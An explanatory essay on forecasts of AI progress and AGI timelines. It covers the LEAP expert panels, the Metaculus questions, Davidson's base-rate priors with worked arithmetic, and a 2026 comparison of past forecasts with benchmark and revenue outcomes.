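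The panel's shorter-term forecasts are difficult to reconcile. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the experts' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 takes about three years. The two medians may come from different experts, so no single expert necessarily holds both views. Still, a fivefold slowdown starting within months needs an explanation, such as a compute shortage, and most forecasts of one put it closer to 2028 or later.

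The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than the other groups did. Among panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, their estimate rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%.

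An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand a panel's result. Forecasters read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, reported the experts' average of 23% for the rapid scenario as the chance that it would happen. The two can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects a clear majority to choose another scenario, while one who gives rapid progress a 23% chance may expect everyone to choose it if it happens.

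The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the blogger titotal explained the error, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030. Respondents who expected much less had no scenario that fitted their view.

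### Metaculus

Metaculus has two main questions about general AI.

The harder question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, answer expert-level questions in many subjects and solve job-interview programming problems. Its median was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and only one month later than that by July.

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It replaces the car and programming tasks with the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and an old Atari game, and its Turing test and language questions are easier. The table shows how its median has changed, using figures from Anthony's page, an older copy of that page, Metaculus's July list, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like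 AI by 2026* (2023).

| Forecast made | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years |

For three years, forecasters have put weakly general AI about two years away. This isn't strong evidence against them. If the chance of arrival is the same every month and the median wait is two years, there is a 35% chance that it won't arrive within three years, in which case the median arrival date will have moved back by three years. The question also requires one system to pass all four tests. Somebody has to run them, and AI companies have little reason to test a new model on a 1980s video game, which is one of the four.

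### Davidson's base rates

A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except how long people had been trying to build AGI could still estimate its chances. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI and did not. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After N failures in a row:

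Chance that the next trial fails = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of failure in 2021 was 65/66, in 2022 it was 66/67, and so on. To get the chance of 16 more failures, we multiply these fractions together, and almost everything cancels:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

At the end of 2020, this rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years without success and ten years left, and the chance falls to 10/81, or 12%. The median arrival date is always about as many years in the future as the starting date is in the past. It was 2085 at the end of 2020 and would be 2097 at the end of 2026, so every year without AGI moves it two years later.

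Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start, because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/X, his preferred version of the rule becomes:

Chance of AGI in the next m trials = m / (X + N + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious research goals had taken, including technologies that changed the nature of work and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as his central value. The table applies the formula to the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

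| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Choosing a later start more than doubles the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule, but hardly changes it with Davidson's values. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from either 20 or 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the chance below about 5%, someone would need to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

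The definition of a trial matters more than the start date. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that using days instead of years could change the conclusions, but for the date in this example, counting 768 months of failure with 192 to go also gives 20%. The answer changes if trials measure effort instead of time. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years or in the compute used for the largest AI system. With a 1956 start, his central estimate rises from 4% for calendar years to 8% for researcher-years and 15% for compute.

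These inputs raise the estimate because they were growing fast. As a simplified example, suppose compute doubled 40 times between 1956 and 2020 and will double another 20 times by 2036. If each doubling is a trial, Laplace's rule gives 20/61, or 33%, instead of 20%. Training compute has since doubled about every 5.2 months, and at that pace the 20 doublings would be complete in late 2029. A forecaster who counts compute should therefore place much of the probability of AGI before compute growth slows.

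Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

One LessWrong reader of Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, arguing that nobody can identify a "first trial" or say how likely it was to succeed. Davidson admits that this probability is hard to pin down and that it affects the result more than any other input. The method also ignores evidence about how close AI now is to AGI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be combined with other evidence, which can easily outweigh it. For example, if someone starts with an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and then sees results that are ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 47%.

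### How the forecasts have turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of LEAP, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

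The table lists his main examples, with the spring 2026 time-horizon forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
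| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
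| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, and those of most panelists in every group were even lower. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would fade, and that he mistakenly treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line.

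The second mistake is easy to make. On a steady trend, the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor. If a model scores 2% and its odds double every four months, it scores about 4% after four months. Someone who extends that two-point gain in a straight line will predict 14% after two years, but the trend gives 57%.

The forecasts for mathematics were furthest off. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues). There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

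In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably right but says formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted progress of this kind in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The rows of the table are not independent tests, since the same few models produced most of the results. Todd also selected the examples himself, including his own forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has reached a similar view. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated spending on training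 runs.

The public expected even less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Of those five, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true.

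The other four forecasts gave dates that were too early. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023.

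AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, which are more likely to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. It also judged Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists by checking whether hospitals employed fewer radiologists, which is a slightly different claim.

Todd is less critical of company leaders. He suggests that what they say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18, or one to three times as long as they predict. At the start of 2025, they put AGI two to five years away. If the same rule held, it would arrive between 2027 and 2040. But the rule comes from short-term predictions, and errors about a vaguely defined milestone several years away could easily be larger.

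### Whether slow benchmark forecasts mean slow AGI forecasts

One view is that past underestimates of AI progress suggest that AGI forecasts are also too late. Largely the same people underestimated mathematics, coding and time horizons and put AGI in 2050, and they probably made the same assumptions about how fast AI improves. Their dates have also tended to move earlier as results came in. The AI Impacts median moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. A forecaster who expects the next survey to give an earlier date should already be giving that date.

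Mathematics strengthens this case. Todd had expected AI to do well on difficult problems with known answers but to lack the insight to solve open ones. If the results of September and October hold up, that gap was much smaller than he thought. Other gaps that experts rely on, such as the one between coding tests and research, might also be small.

The other answer is that benchmarks measure the skills that AI companies find easiest to train, so faster progress on them is weak evidence of progress on other skills. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that AI is already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. He thinks it falls short because it gets confused, invents facts, lacks initiative and doesn't understand its situation well. If those are the obstacles, a model that goes from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath may have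 come only a little closer to AGI. Alexander still thinks AI is improving in these areas about as fast as its time horizons are lengthening. He puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

The forecasting record partly supports this second answer. The errors were largest for mathematics and coding tests and smaller for AI's use at work, where most forecasters said 4% and the outcome was 5.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But those outcomes depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so a forecaster can be right about the economy and still be wrong about AGI. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI would do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do nearly all of it.

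We can compare the two answers by splitting the panel's 24-year wait, from 2026 to 2050, into two parts. An expert might expect AI to need 6 years to master tasks that are easy to check and another 18 to acquire judgement, reliability and the ability to learn on the job. If the first part takes only 2 years and the second still takes 18, AGI arrives in 2046. If both parts go three times as fast as the expert expected, it arrives in 2034. The panel's median doesn't show how its members divide the wait, so we can't tell from the benchmark results alone which correction to make.
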